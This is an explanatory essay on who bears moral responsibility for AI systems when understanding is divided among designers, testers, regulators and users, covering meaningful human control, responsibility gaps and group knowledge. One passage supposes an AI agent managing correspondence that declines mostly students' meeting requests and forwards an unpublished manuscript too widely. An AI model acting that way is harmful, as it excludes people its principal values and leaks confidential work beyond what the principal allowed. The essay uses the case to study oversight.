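# Whether one person must understand an AI system or many people can understand it between them

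## Why it matters who understands an AI system

Moral responsibility for AI concerns who, if anyone, should answer for what an AI system does. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are responsible for an outcome when they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The knowledge condition is hard to apply to AI systems because many people build, test, regulate and run them, and usually each person knows only a part of the system. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers disagree about whether somebody can be responsible only if one person understands the whole system, or whether it is enough that many people understand it between them.

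One example is hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Emergency departments use another kind of tool, a model that uses what staff know about a patient on arrival to estimate the risk that the patient will get worse. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of such models in adults and found an average AUC of 0.874. A model with that AUC gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 87% of the time.

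Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores how urgently patients need care. The designer knows that the model fills in a normal blood pressure whenever the reading is missing. The tester knows how well the model ranked patients in old records, which were nearly complete. An official at the regulator knows the model's intended use and test results because the manufacturer submitted them. The triage nurse knows that on crowded nights the model scores patients before anyone has taken their blood pressure. These facts imply that on crowded nights the model will rate some very sick patients as safe to wait, but none of the four people has put them together.

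In practice, understanding of an AI system is divided along its supply chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers, the organizations that adapt a model and put it to work, are often less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want from the system, but may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain.

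Real systems suffer from missing knowledge as well as divided knowledge, though, and people can't make up for a test that nobody ran by sharing what they know. Ashour and El-Banna found that many triage studies reported too little about calibration (whether patients with a predicted risk of 20% do get worse about 20% of the time) and tested too little on patients from outside the original data.

### Control and knowledge

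*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) gives a current version of the two classic conditions for responsibility, both of which apply to someone who was a cause of the outcome. The control condition requires that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause it, for example because nobody was forcing them. The knowledge condition requires that the person did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

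The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds that ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a drilling team has strong incentives to finish fast. So the knowledge condition covers what people could and should have known as well as what they did know. In the invented hospital, the nurse could hardly have guessed what the software does with an empty field. The designer has a weaker excuse, since anyone who writes a rule for missing readings can ask how often readings go missing.

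People also seem to link the two conditions. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system whose drone crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

### Meaningful human control and the tracing condition

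The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many states wanted humans, not computers, to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. The principle was widely accepted, but there was little agreement on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out a philosophical theory of it that was also meant to cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They propose two necessary conditions. The "tracking" condition is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.

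The tracing condition is the one that concerns understanding. Among the people involved in designing, programming, operating and deploying the system, there must be at least one human who meets two clauses:

- (a) this person "understands or is in the position to understand" the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use in the world;
- (b) this person also sees, or could see, that other people may justifiably blame them, or respond to them morally in some other way, for what the system does, given their own role in it.

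Clause (b) adapts an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that people own their decisions only if they see that others may hold them to account. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot afterwards blame the coin. The word "tracing" also has an earlier use, in cases where responsibility traces back to the same person's earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from a machine's behaviour back through a chain of people, which raises the question of who in the chain has to understand what.

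Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone to be "in the position to understand", which is weaker than requiring understanding, so an engineer who would spot the crowded-night failure if asked the right question might qualify. But both clauses of their condition must be true of the same person at the same time, so they find a gap where programmers know a weapon's limits and only the commander expects to answer for its use. The single-understander requirement is the reading on which one person must have all the needed understanding. The theory is less clear about how much of a large system that person must understand.

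The requirement for at least one human remains in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) repeats it, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Worries about divided responsibility are older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson proposed asking what each official caused and whether they acted voluntarily. He rejected the usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole.

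Under that approach, an official may offer a familiar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson points out that if the excuse works for one official, it works for each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, setting aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the outcome. He also concedes that even after an investigator has given every individual their due share of blame, the harm may be far larger than all the shares together.

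Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, she found it at four levels:

- Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate modules.
- Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable.
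- Hardware may be at fault, or the interface between hardware and code.

Machine learning makes harms harder to trace, because developers often build on a model that another company has trained, and many people worked on that model too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet, not as something unknowable.

Many people can be involved in a matter without their understanding being divided. If ten committee members have all read and understood the same full report, each of them understands the matter. The harder case is the invented hospital, where different people each hold only part of the needed understanding. This is called distributed understanding.

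The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry, that the needed knowledge may not exist anywhere. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer gives the operator control by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the machine changes the rules by which it acts. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor anybody else could have predicted this particular behaviour. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, although it seems that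 somebody should be.

Matthias's argument is strongest for particular events. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warning, which is a decision people make knowingly. The argument applies less well to a triage model that stays fixed after installation, because its makers could have tested what it does with a missing reading. Matthias also assumed that people can probe a neural network only from outside, by giving it test inputs. Researchers can now read some of what networks store, so that part of his argument has weakened since 2004.

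Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that bureaucracies and companies were producing responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. They think Matthias described only one kind, a gap in culpability, where everyone has a legitimate excuse. Others arise when people cannot explain their own AI-assisted decisions to each other, when public agencies cannot explain theirs to citizens, and when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes views on how serious the problem is, ranging from "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope.

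### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has more than one sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several, and Porter and colleagues adapt his list to AI. Five senses matter when understanding is divided among several people, and only some of them require any understanding.

| Sense | Meaning | Example from the invented hospital | Does it require understanding? |
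|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The person's act or omission was one of the causes | The designer wrote the rule for missing readings | No |
| Having a duty | The person's role carries a task or obligation | The nurse must check on waiting patients | Not as such, but the duty should be one the person can carry out |
| Being answerable | Others may reasonably ask the person for their reasons | A manager explains why the hospital bought the tool | Yes, if answering for an outcome means having been its author |
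| Being blameworthy | The person is answerable and fell short of a moral duty or standard of care | The tester noticed that the records were unusually complete and kept quiet | Yes |
| Being liable | The law may punish the person or make them pay | The hospital compensates a patient's family | It depends: many crimes require intention, recklessness or knowledge, while strict liability does not |

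Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean blameworthiness, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to mean the duty to explain oneself.

In practice, a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although investigators had also documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they treat the case as an example of liability falling on the nearest human. Elish (2019) calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone with limited knowledge and control who takes the blame for a wider failure. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses "nominal responsibility" for cases where a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to step in.

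Responsibility can be individual, shared or corporate. Individual responsibility is one person's responsibility for their own acts or omissions. Responsibility is shared when several people bear it for the same outcome, perhaps in different degrees. Corporate responsibility belongs to the organization itself, such as the hospital or the manufacturer. The law already treats organizations as persons that can owe duties and pay damages. People disagree more about whether an organization can deserve blame beyond that of its members. Porter and colleagues say that it can be morally responsible, but only in a sense that ultimately reduces to its members' agency. Thompson thinks the dispute has little practical effect, because individuals will feel the penalties and have to carry out the reforms either way.

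### Knowing that a system works and understanding how

Someone can know a good deal about a system without understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well. It was responding to the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not. Someone who had seen only the test results would know that the classifier gave the right answers, but they would need to know about the snow to understand how it arrived at them and to predict that it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

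The AUC of 0.874 is knowledge of the first sort. A hospital can learn from it how well models ranked patients in the studies, but not what a model does when a reading is missing. Understanding a system here means grasping how its parts produce its behaviour well enough to say what would happen if something changed. These parts may include people and working routines. In the invented hospital, a line of code and a habit on the ward together cause the failure, so even complete knowledge of the code would not reveal it.

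It is unclear which of these the tracing condition requires. Clause (a) mentions capabilities and effects, and a careful tester might know a lot about both without knowing how the model works inside. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the condition to scientific research and makes it stricter, requiring that one or more scientists be able to trace, by the standards of their own discipline, how the thing works or unfolds. The choice affects how easily people can divide the work. A colleague can pass on a fact in a sentence, and the listener can rely on it without being able to check it. Understanding is harder to pass on because the listener has to see how the facts relate to each other.

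### The question and five answers

Can understanding that exists only in parts, held by different people, make anyone responsible for what an AI system does? There are five main answers:

- One person must understand the system and know that they will answer for it, or nobody is properly in control.
- An organization can know what none of its members knows, and can be responsible because of what it knows.
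- People who each know a part can be responsible together for what they jointly bring about.
- Knowledge may stay divided as long as some person or office, an integrator, has the job of joining it into one judgement about the system.
- Either a gap remains whatever people arrange, or responsibility does not need understanding in the first place.

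## The view that one person must understand the system

A system can be out of human control even when the people behind it know, between them, everything they need to know about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue this with the example of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once launched, and which nobody intends to misuse. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it.

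If the weapon then kills civilians, the programmers have met clause (a) of the tracing condition, since they understood what the weapon could and could not do. The commanders have met clause (b), since they knew they would answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless think there is "arguably" a responsibility gap, because no individual knew the limits and "at the same time" accepted the role. They also describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. That commander is clearly culpable. The weapon is no better than in the first case, but one person has both the knowledge and the role. The comparison is imperfect, because this attack is also deliberate.

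The same thing can happen with cars. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a manufacturer that knows the limits of its driving software, and perhaps of the people who will supervise it, but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents to drivers. The drivers know they are responsible but badly overestimate the car or their own ability to take back control in time.

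### Why it should be one person

The most practical argument concerns prevention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that there are always individuals who are "capable and motivated" to stop harm before it happens, as well as someone to blame after an accident. To stop harm, a person has to notice a hazard and regard it as their problem. The programmers notice the hazard but leave it to the commanders, who would act on it if they knew about it.

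There is some evidence that real organizations have this problem. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports on a focus group in which 11 Dutch driving examiners discussed the driver-assistance features in consumer cars. The examiners thought that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand these features. This is a small group's opinion, and it doesn't show that accidents result. The article lists the connection between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety as a topic for future research.

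The prevention argument also supports less than it seems to, because a commander could avoid a disaster by obeying a one-line warning, such as not to use the weapon near villages, without understanding the reason for it. The best reply is that a warning covers only the situations its writers thought of, while somebody who understands the weapon can work out what it will do in a new situation.

Another argument is that hazards often lie in how parts interact, so people who each look at one part will miss them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a great deal about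 supervising students and would reject this pattern, yet a reviewer who judged the refusals one at a time would approve them all. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a sensible reason each time, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than the leader would allow.

Somebody therefore has to look at the whole week and know what the leader values. This is a good argument for bringing information together, but a weaker one for having one person understand everything, because someone who didn't know how the agent worked could see the pattern in a simple tally of refusals by type.

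Blame also requires a person who can understand the complaint and reply to it. Clause (b) requires such a person, following Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people must own their decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system whose behaviour nobody understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to reasons that belong to someone else.

If a bereaved family asks why the weapon killed their relatives, the programmers can explain why it failed to recognize civilians but not why anyone used it there. The commander can explain that choice only by citing abilities the weapon did not have. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give victims' legitimate discontent as one reason for keeping humans responsible, and two partial answers may well leave a family discontented.

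However, the family could have one complaint against the programmers for keeping quiet and another against the commander for not learning about the weapon. The person a complaint is addressed to also doesn't need to have understood the failure in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defends "strict moral answerability", which holds that whoever deploys an AI agent must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

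### How much that person must understand

The single-understander requirement comes in three strengths:

- Strong: one person understands every part of the system.
- Moderate: one person understands the capabilities, limits and effects that matter for the decision at hand.
- Weak: one person is merely "in the position to understand" those capabilities and effects.

The strong version is too demanding for most modern technology, since no one person understands every part of an airliner. The moderate version is the easiest to defend, but it still asks a lot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

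- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision than usual;
- whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how well trained its operators are.

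A general could know the software thoroughly and still get most of the items on this list wrong, because they depend on the place, the enemy and the staff. Saxon expected the list to strain a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that commanders need proper training and that a legal duty to take responsibility will not be enough without it. It is even harder to say whether anyone could meet the moderate version for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable models of its time.

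Veluwenkamp (2022) restates the condition in a way that may be easier to satisfy. At least one person must have the right mental and physical capacities for their role and be aware of that role and the responsibility it brings. How much this person must understand then depends on the role. A commander who decides where to use a weapon would need to know its limits, but a technician who only maintains its sensors might not.

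The weak version, the wording of clause (a), raises the question of how close to understanding a person must be. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of people who are not close enough: a person with a thermometer who has never heard that mercury expands, and the supervisor of an automated vehicle who doesn't know the traffic rules. Both lack the background knowledge they would need to make sense of what they saw.

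If people who could find out by asking also counted as being in the position to understand, the commanders would satisfy clause (a), because they could have asked the programmers. The programmers arguably satisfy clause (b), which requires only that they were in the position to understand that others might blame them, because they could easily have realized that others might blame them for keeping quiet. In the weapon example, though, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the person to be aware that others will attribute the weapon's behaviour to them. The example therefore shows a clear gap only if the requirement is stricter than the one in their definition.

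The stricter reading fits the prevention argument better. Someone who could understand a hazard but has never thought about it won't prevent anything.

### One person or several

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first require that a system's behaviour be traceable to the understanding of "one or more relevant human persons", which might allow several people to hold the understanding jointly. They then explain this as meaning that "at least one human agent" meets both clauses, so some individual must meet both alone. Their advice to designers is looser than either wording, requiring only that the different people along the chain can do their own tasks and are well aware of their responsibility.

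Later restatements vary in the same way. One of the most recent, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), describes a chain of control running from operators back to designers and regulators.

| Source | Who must understand | What they must understand or have |
|---|---|---|
| Mecacci and Santoni de Sio | One or more people | The system's capabilities and, at the same time, their own responsibility |
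| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | At least one relevant person, but later "person or persons" | A proper moral and technical understanding of the system |
| Santoni de Sio and colleagues | At least one person, ideally more | The system's capabilities and their own role, each to some degree |
| Veluwenkamp | At least one person | The capacities their role requires, and awareness of the role |
| Calvert | One or more people | What the system can and cannot do, and their own role |
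| *Human-controllable AI* | At least one person | The system's functions, or the ability to understand them |
| *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* | At least one person | The system's capabilities, plus a suitable position to bear responsibility |

None of these authors asks for one person who understands every part. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio come closest to allowing a group, because they say the danger arises when knowledge of the limits and acceptance of responsibility do not belong to "the same (group of) persons". They don't explain how a group would have both.

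The difference matters when people try to measure control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring table for automated vehicles, in which assessors rate each person from 0 to 5 on operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of their own moral responsibility. Only the highest score anyone gets in each category counts, and the final score is the lowest of those four. In their trial case of a car that either a human or a computer can drive, the final score was 2 because the highest score for each kind of understanding was 2.

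If we apply the table to the weapon and assume full marks for control and involvement, the programmers might score 5 for understanding the weapon and 1 for accepting responsibility, while the commanders score 1 and 5. The highest score in each column is 5, so the final score is 5, the maximum. A table that required one person to have both qualities would take each person's lower score first, giving a final score of 1. Santoni de Sio and colleagues still write that at least one agent must have both technical expertise and moral awareness, but their table would give full marks to an arrangement that the 2018 paper treats as a gap.

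### The pilot who relies on others

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot who depends heavily on what other people know. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but can override it, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Before flying, the pilot has a duty to check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. The pilot inevitably relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If the pilot has done everything properly and an accident still happens, one of these people may be responsible, or designers who failed to understand the system.

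This is hard to reconcile with the weapon example. The designers are responsible for the accident because they did not understand the aircraft, but the commanders' failure to understand the weapon leaves nobody responsible. Perhaps the designers should have understood the aircraft, while the untrained commanders could not have understood the weapon. But then what each person ought to have known matters more than whether any one of them knew enough alone.

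A defender of the requirement can reply that the pilot meets the moderate version. The pilot knows what the collision system is for and when to follow or override it, and can leave its inner workings to others. This describes pilots' work reasonably well. But if a pilot may rely on an inspector's signature, a commander could presumably rely on a programmer's. How well people check and share information may then matter as much as any one person's understanding.

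The paper also appeals to the extended mind, the idea that thinking can take place partly in tools and surroundings as well as in the brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this idea to treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which a person decides and acts. This lets them apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, which were written for a single mind, to a person and a machine together. But if the mechanism can extend into machines, why can't the understanding extend to colleagues? One possible answer is that the mechanism still belongs to one person, however far it extends. Even so, the idea makes the requirement easier to meet, because a commander with a good manual or decision aid might count as understanding more.

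### Testing the weapon example

Telling the commanders about the weapon's limits would solve the problem, as the single-understander view predicts, but a joint procedure might solve it too. Suppose the programmers list the conditions in which the weapon can't tell civilians from fighters, the commanders' staff list the conditions around the target, and each group accepts responsibility for its list. If any condition appears on both lists, a clerk blocks the launch. Nobody has to know both why the weapon fails and what the target area is like, but the weapon's limits now affect the decision and each person has accepted part of the responsibility.

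The clerk knows only that two lists match. A defender might say that this is enough understanding for the clerk to count as the one person, but then the requirement is so weak that it hardly differs from the competing views.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a related proposal by the legal scholar Mark Roorda that commanders can keep autonomous weapons under control by following NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that social and legal rules help to determine who is in control, but object that commanders may be unable to make the judgements that official procedures require. This is a good objection to a procedure that leaves the whole assessment to the commander, but a weaker one to a procedure that gives each judgement to somebody who can make it. Calvert cites Merel Ekelhof's argument that control in military decision-making is already distributed, and that human control need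 not involve a direct link to the weapon.

The example also probably contains no responsibility gap. One could blame the programmers for their silence, the commanders for using a weapon they had not learned about, and whoever sent the commanders out untrained. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. The weapon example fits that argument well because very little in it depends on AI, and the same confusion could arise over an ordinary missile with an unreliable fuse.

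The weapon example also doesn't divide technical understanding the way the invented hospital does. The programmers know all the relevant limits but lack a sense of responsibility. In the hospital, no one person knows enough to see that the model will fail on crowded nights. The weapon example therefore can't show that one person must have all the technical understanding, and that claim has to rest on the argument about interacting parts.

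An example favours the single-understander view over its rivals only if the people in it shared what they knew and followed a sound procedure, yet were not properly in control. The most likely example is a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the procedure. If the weapon encounters something that is on nobody's list, the clerk will find no match and let the launch go ahead, while a commander who understood the weapon might stop it. But a commander with an hour to spare could call the programmers instead of relying on their own understanding. The requirement is therefore most plausible when somebody must decide quickly in unfamiliar conditions.

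## The view that an organization can know what none of its members knows

The clerk who blocks a launch because two lists match does not know why the attack would kill civilians. But the army may know, since its staff wrote both lists and its procedure stopped the launch. Some philosophers think an organization can know things in this way even if none of its members does, and can be responsible for what it does with that knowledge.

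People often talk as if organizations knew things, as when they say a company knew its product was dangerous. On a summative account of such statements, a group knows something only if all, most or some of its members know it. On a non-summative account, a group can know something that no member knows.

The same choice arises for belief. Gilbert and Pilchman's *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. Philosophers usually think that people know something only if it is true and they believe it for good reasons. Defenders of a non-summative account of knowledge therefore have to explain how a group can believe something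 its members do not, and how it can have good reasons for the belief.

### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert rejects summative accounts because people can express a shared belief that none of them holds privately. In her example, Joe tells Karen that it's a lovely day, and Karen agrees, both just to be pleasant. When Fred then grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" What she says seems correct, whatever she and Joe privately think.

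Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. People believe something collectively when they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body", which means roughly that they must speak and act together as a single believer would. They make the commitment by openly showing that they are ready to make it, and normally no one can withdraw from it alone. They also owe it to each other to keep the commitment, so a member who contradicts the shared belief while speaking for the group can expect a rebuke, though that member may still say "Personally, I doubt it." Members can even commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader announces, so they may not know what they collectively believe.

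Gilbert's account fits official company positions well, but some critics say it describes acceptance, not belief. To accept something is to adopt it as a premise for some purpose, as a lawyer does with a client's innocence. Acceptance is voluntary and aims at what is useful, whereas belief is involuntary and aims at truth. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that whoever accepts something must have chosen to accept it. Six strangers on a train who agree that the carriage is stuffy become a group only by agreeing, so the group could not have chosen its belief beforehand.

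That may show that collective belief isn't acceptance, but it doesn't show that collective belief responds to evidence. If a developer's staff jointly commit to the position that their model is safe, they know no more about the model than before.

### Three reviewers and a decision to release

Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied a different way a group can reach a judgement that its members reject. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) illustrates this with a court of three judges. The same can happen when a company decides whether to release an AI system.

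Suppose the company that makes the invented hospital's triage model has three reviewers. Under its rules, the model is safe to release if and only if three premises are true: the model ranks patients accurately, it handles missing readings, and nurses will catch its remaining mistakes. Each reviewer rejects a different premise.

| | Ranks patients accurately | Copes with missing readings | Nurses will catch mistakes | Safe to release |
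|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on each premise and somebody then applies the rule, each premise passes two to one and the company concludes that the model is safe to release, even though all three reviewers think it is unsafe. If they vote directly on release, they reject it unanimously, but the company has no official reason for its decision because a majority accepts each premise. List points out that, in general, no democratic group can always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and keep its judgements consistent.

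The company's judgement that the model is safe therefore comes from the votes and the rule together, and no reviewer shares it. Whether the company believes it depends on the account of group belief. Quinton would say that it does not, while Gilbert could say that it does, provided the reviewers agreed beforehand to stand by whatever the procedure produced. The philosopher Mohammad Shokri asks whether enough members believe that the claim is true given the group's own considerations, and that most of the others think so too. The reviewers might meet that test if they regarded the votes and the rule as the company's considerations.

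It is much harder to argue that the company knows the model is safe, even if it is. Suppose each reviewer is right about any given premise 80% of the time, independently of the others, and each premise was as likely to be true as false before anyone looked. In a two-to-one vote, the dissenter cancels out one of the other two, so each premise has the same 80% chance of being true as if a single reviewer had accepted it. If the premises are also independent of each other, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the reviewers had unanimously accepted every premise, the chance would have been about 95%. The procedure gives the same answer in both cases because it ignores the size of each majority.

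A company that is right about half the time when the votes split this way doesn't know that its model is safe. Other procedures are more reliable. Suppose the company asks a different specialist about each of the three premises, and a clerk combines the answers. Each specialist is right 98% of the time and has no opinion about the other two premises. If all three say yes, the conclusion is about 94% likely to be true, although none of the specialists has a view on whether the model is safe. This is a better candidate for knowledge that only the company has, and it is closer to how organizations usually divide their work.

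### Social knowing

Alexander Bird has developed the best-known account of knowledge that no individual holds, which he calls social knowing. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote his three conditions for a group that can know things:

- It characteristically produces outputs that are statements about the world.
- It has mechanisms whose function is to make those outputs more likely to be true.
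- The outputs feed into the group's actions or its further thinking.

Bird's main example is science, where researchers publish papers, reviewers check them, and governments and other researchers use them. He imagines a Dr. N., who publishes a result in a reputable journal and dies, and then everyone forgets the result. Povich explains in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* that Bird thinks the scientific community still knows the result because scientists can look it up. But a reclusive Dr. Q. dies without publishing, so the community never learns what she knew. In *Knowing science* (2022), Bird still treats scientific knowledge as social knowing.

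An AI developer could meet the same conditions. Suppose it runs automated tests on every new version of a model. One night a version fails, the system records the failure, and the release software blocks that version. By morning a newer version has replaced it, and nobody reads the record. The tests produced a true statement by a reliable method, and the developer's release process acted on it. On Bird's account, the developer knew the version was faulty.

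### Can such knowledge guide action?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a group cannot rationally act on something no member is aware of. In one of her cases, which Hiller and Randall discuss, the 47 members of a United Nations population commission separately enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to the *New York Times*. No member knows about it. If the members then voted on extra money for programmes for Latinos, they would have no reason to vote yes, so the commission's supposed knowledge would make no difference to what it did. Lackey also doubts that the automatic message was an action of the commission, any more than an elevator door opening is.

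Hiller and Randall reply that the vote is the wrong occasion for using this knowledge, since a person caught off guard may also fail to use something they know. The commission could instead decide in advance to increase the funding if the birth rate rises, and an intern who had never seen the figures could then cast the vote when prompted by the computer. They mention the bridge of a US Navy ship, where the crew steer successfully by a position that no sailor works out alone. Povich makes a similar reply about Dr. N. Scientists who approve a drug that happens to fit a forgotten result act only in accordance with it. But if an automated system finds the result and recommends the drug because of it, the community acts on what it knows, even if the person who clicks "approve" has never heard of Dr. N.

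These replies show that knowledge no member holds can guide action, but only where somebody has connected the information to the decision. The developer's release software would stop a version that failed a test, but would do nothing about a danger that the tests weren't designed to find. A person who had seen the danger could raise it in any meeting.

### Which information counts

Lackey also argues that a group does not know something just because its members could find it out. In her example, one Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. A second officer lives next door to the boy and saw him leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third saw a child of that age in such a T-shirt, walking with a man in a park in the next neighbourhood. Together these facts suggest where the boy is, but nobody has put them together. Logicians would call the conclusion distributed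 knowledge, which is whatever follows from the members' combined knowledge, whether or not anyone has inferred it. But it would be odd to say that the police department knows where the boy probably is, and odd in the same way to say that anyone knows about the triage model's failures on crowded nights.

Hiller and Randall agree that the department doesn't know, and conclude that access to information isn't enough. They think a group knows something only if it has a working structure for processing information of that kind. If every officer had to report to a central computer that matched the reports and printed a notice, the department would know, even if the clerk who delivered the notice never read it. The department would not know if the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, even though every officer would be thinking the same things in both cases. On this view, a group's knowledge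 can depend on its equipment as well as its members' minds. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* defends a more moderate position, that some group knowledge goes beyond what any member knows but all of it depends on features of individuals.

Hiller and Randall say that a department without such a system should probably still answer for not having one, because finding missing children is part of its job. The manufacturer of the triage model is in a similar position if it never gave its designer and its tester a way to share what they knew.

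### Whether group knowledge floats free of evidence

If members can decide what their group believes, they may also be able to decide what evidence it has. In *When Do Groups Know*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey first considers a jury, the example that best supports this idea. A judge excludes reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes. Every juror has good reason to think him guilty, but the jury may be justified in believing him innocent because it is allowed to consider only the admissible evidence.

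But a company could also set aside what its members know for profit. Lackey imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking causes lung cancer, but for financial and legal reasons nobody will accept the evidence on the company's behalf. If the company's evidence is only what its members jointly accept, it has no reason to print warnings. It could even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless, based on a few small studies in which nobody fell ill. Lackey considers this result absurd.

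*An anchored joint acceptance account of group justification* replies that a group still gets its reasons from joint acceptance, but the evidence that others can expect it to take into account depends on its members. The group therefore cannot make its belief better justified by refusing to look at evidence. If engineers at an AI developer had seen a bad test result, the result would count against the developer's belief that the model was safe, even if the release committee had refused to discuss it.

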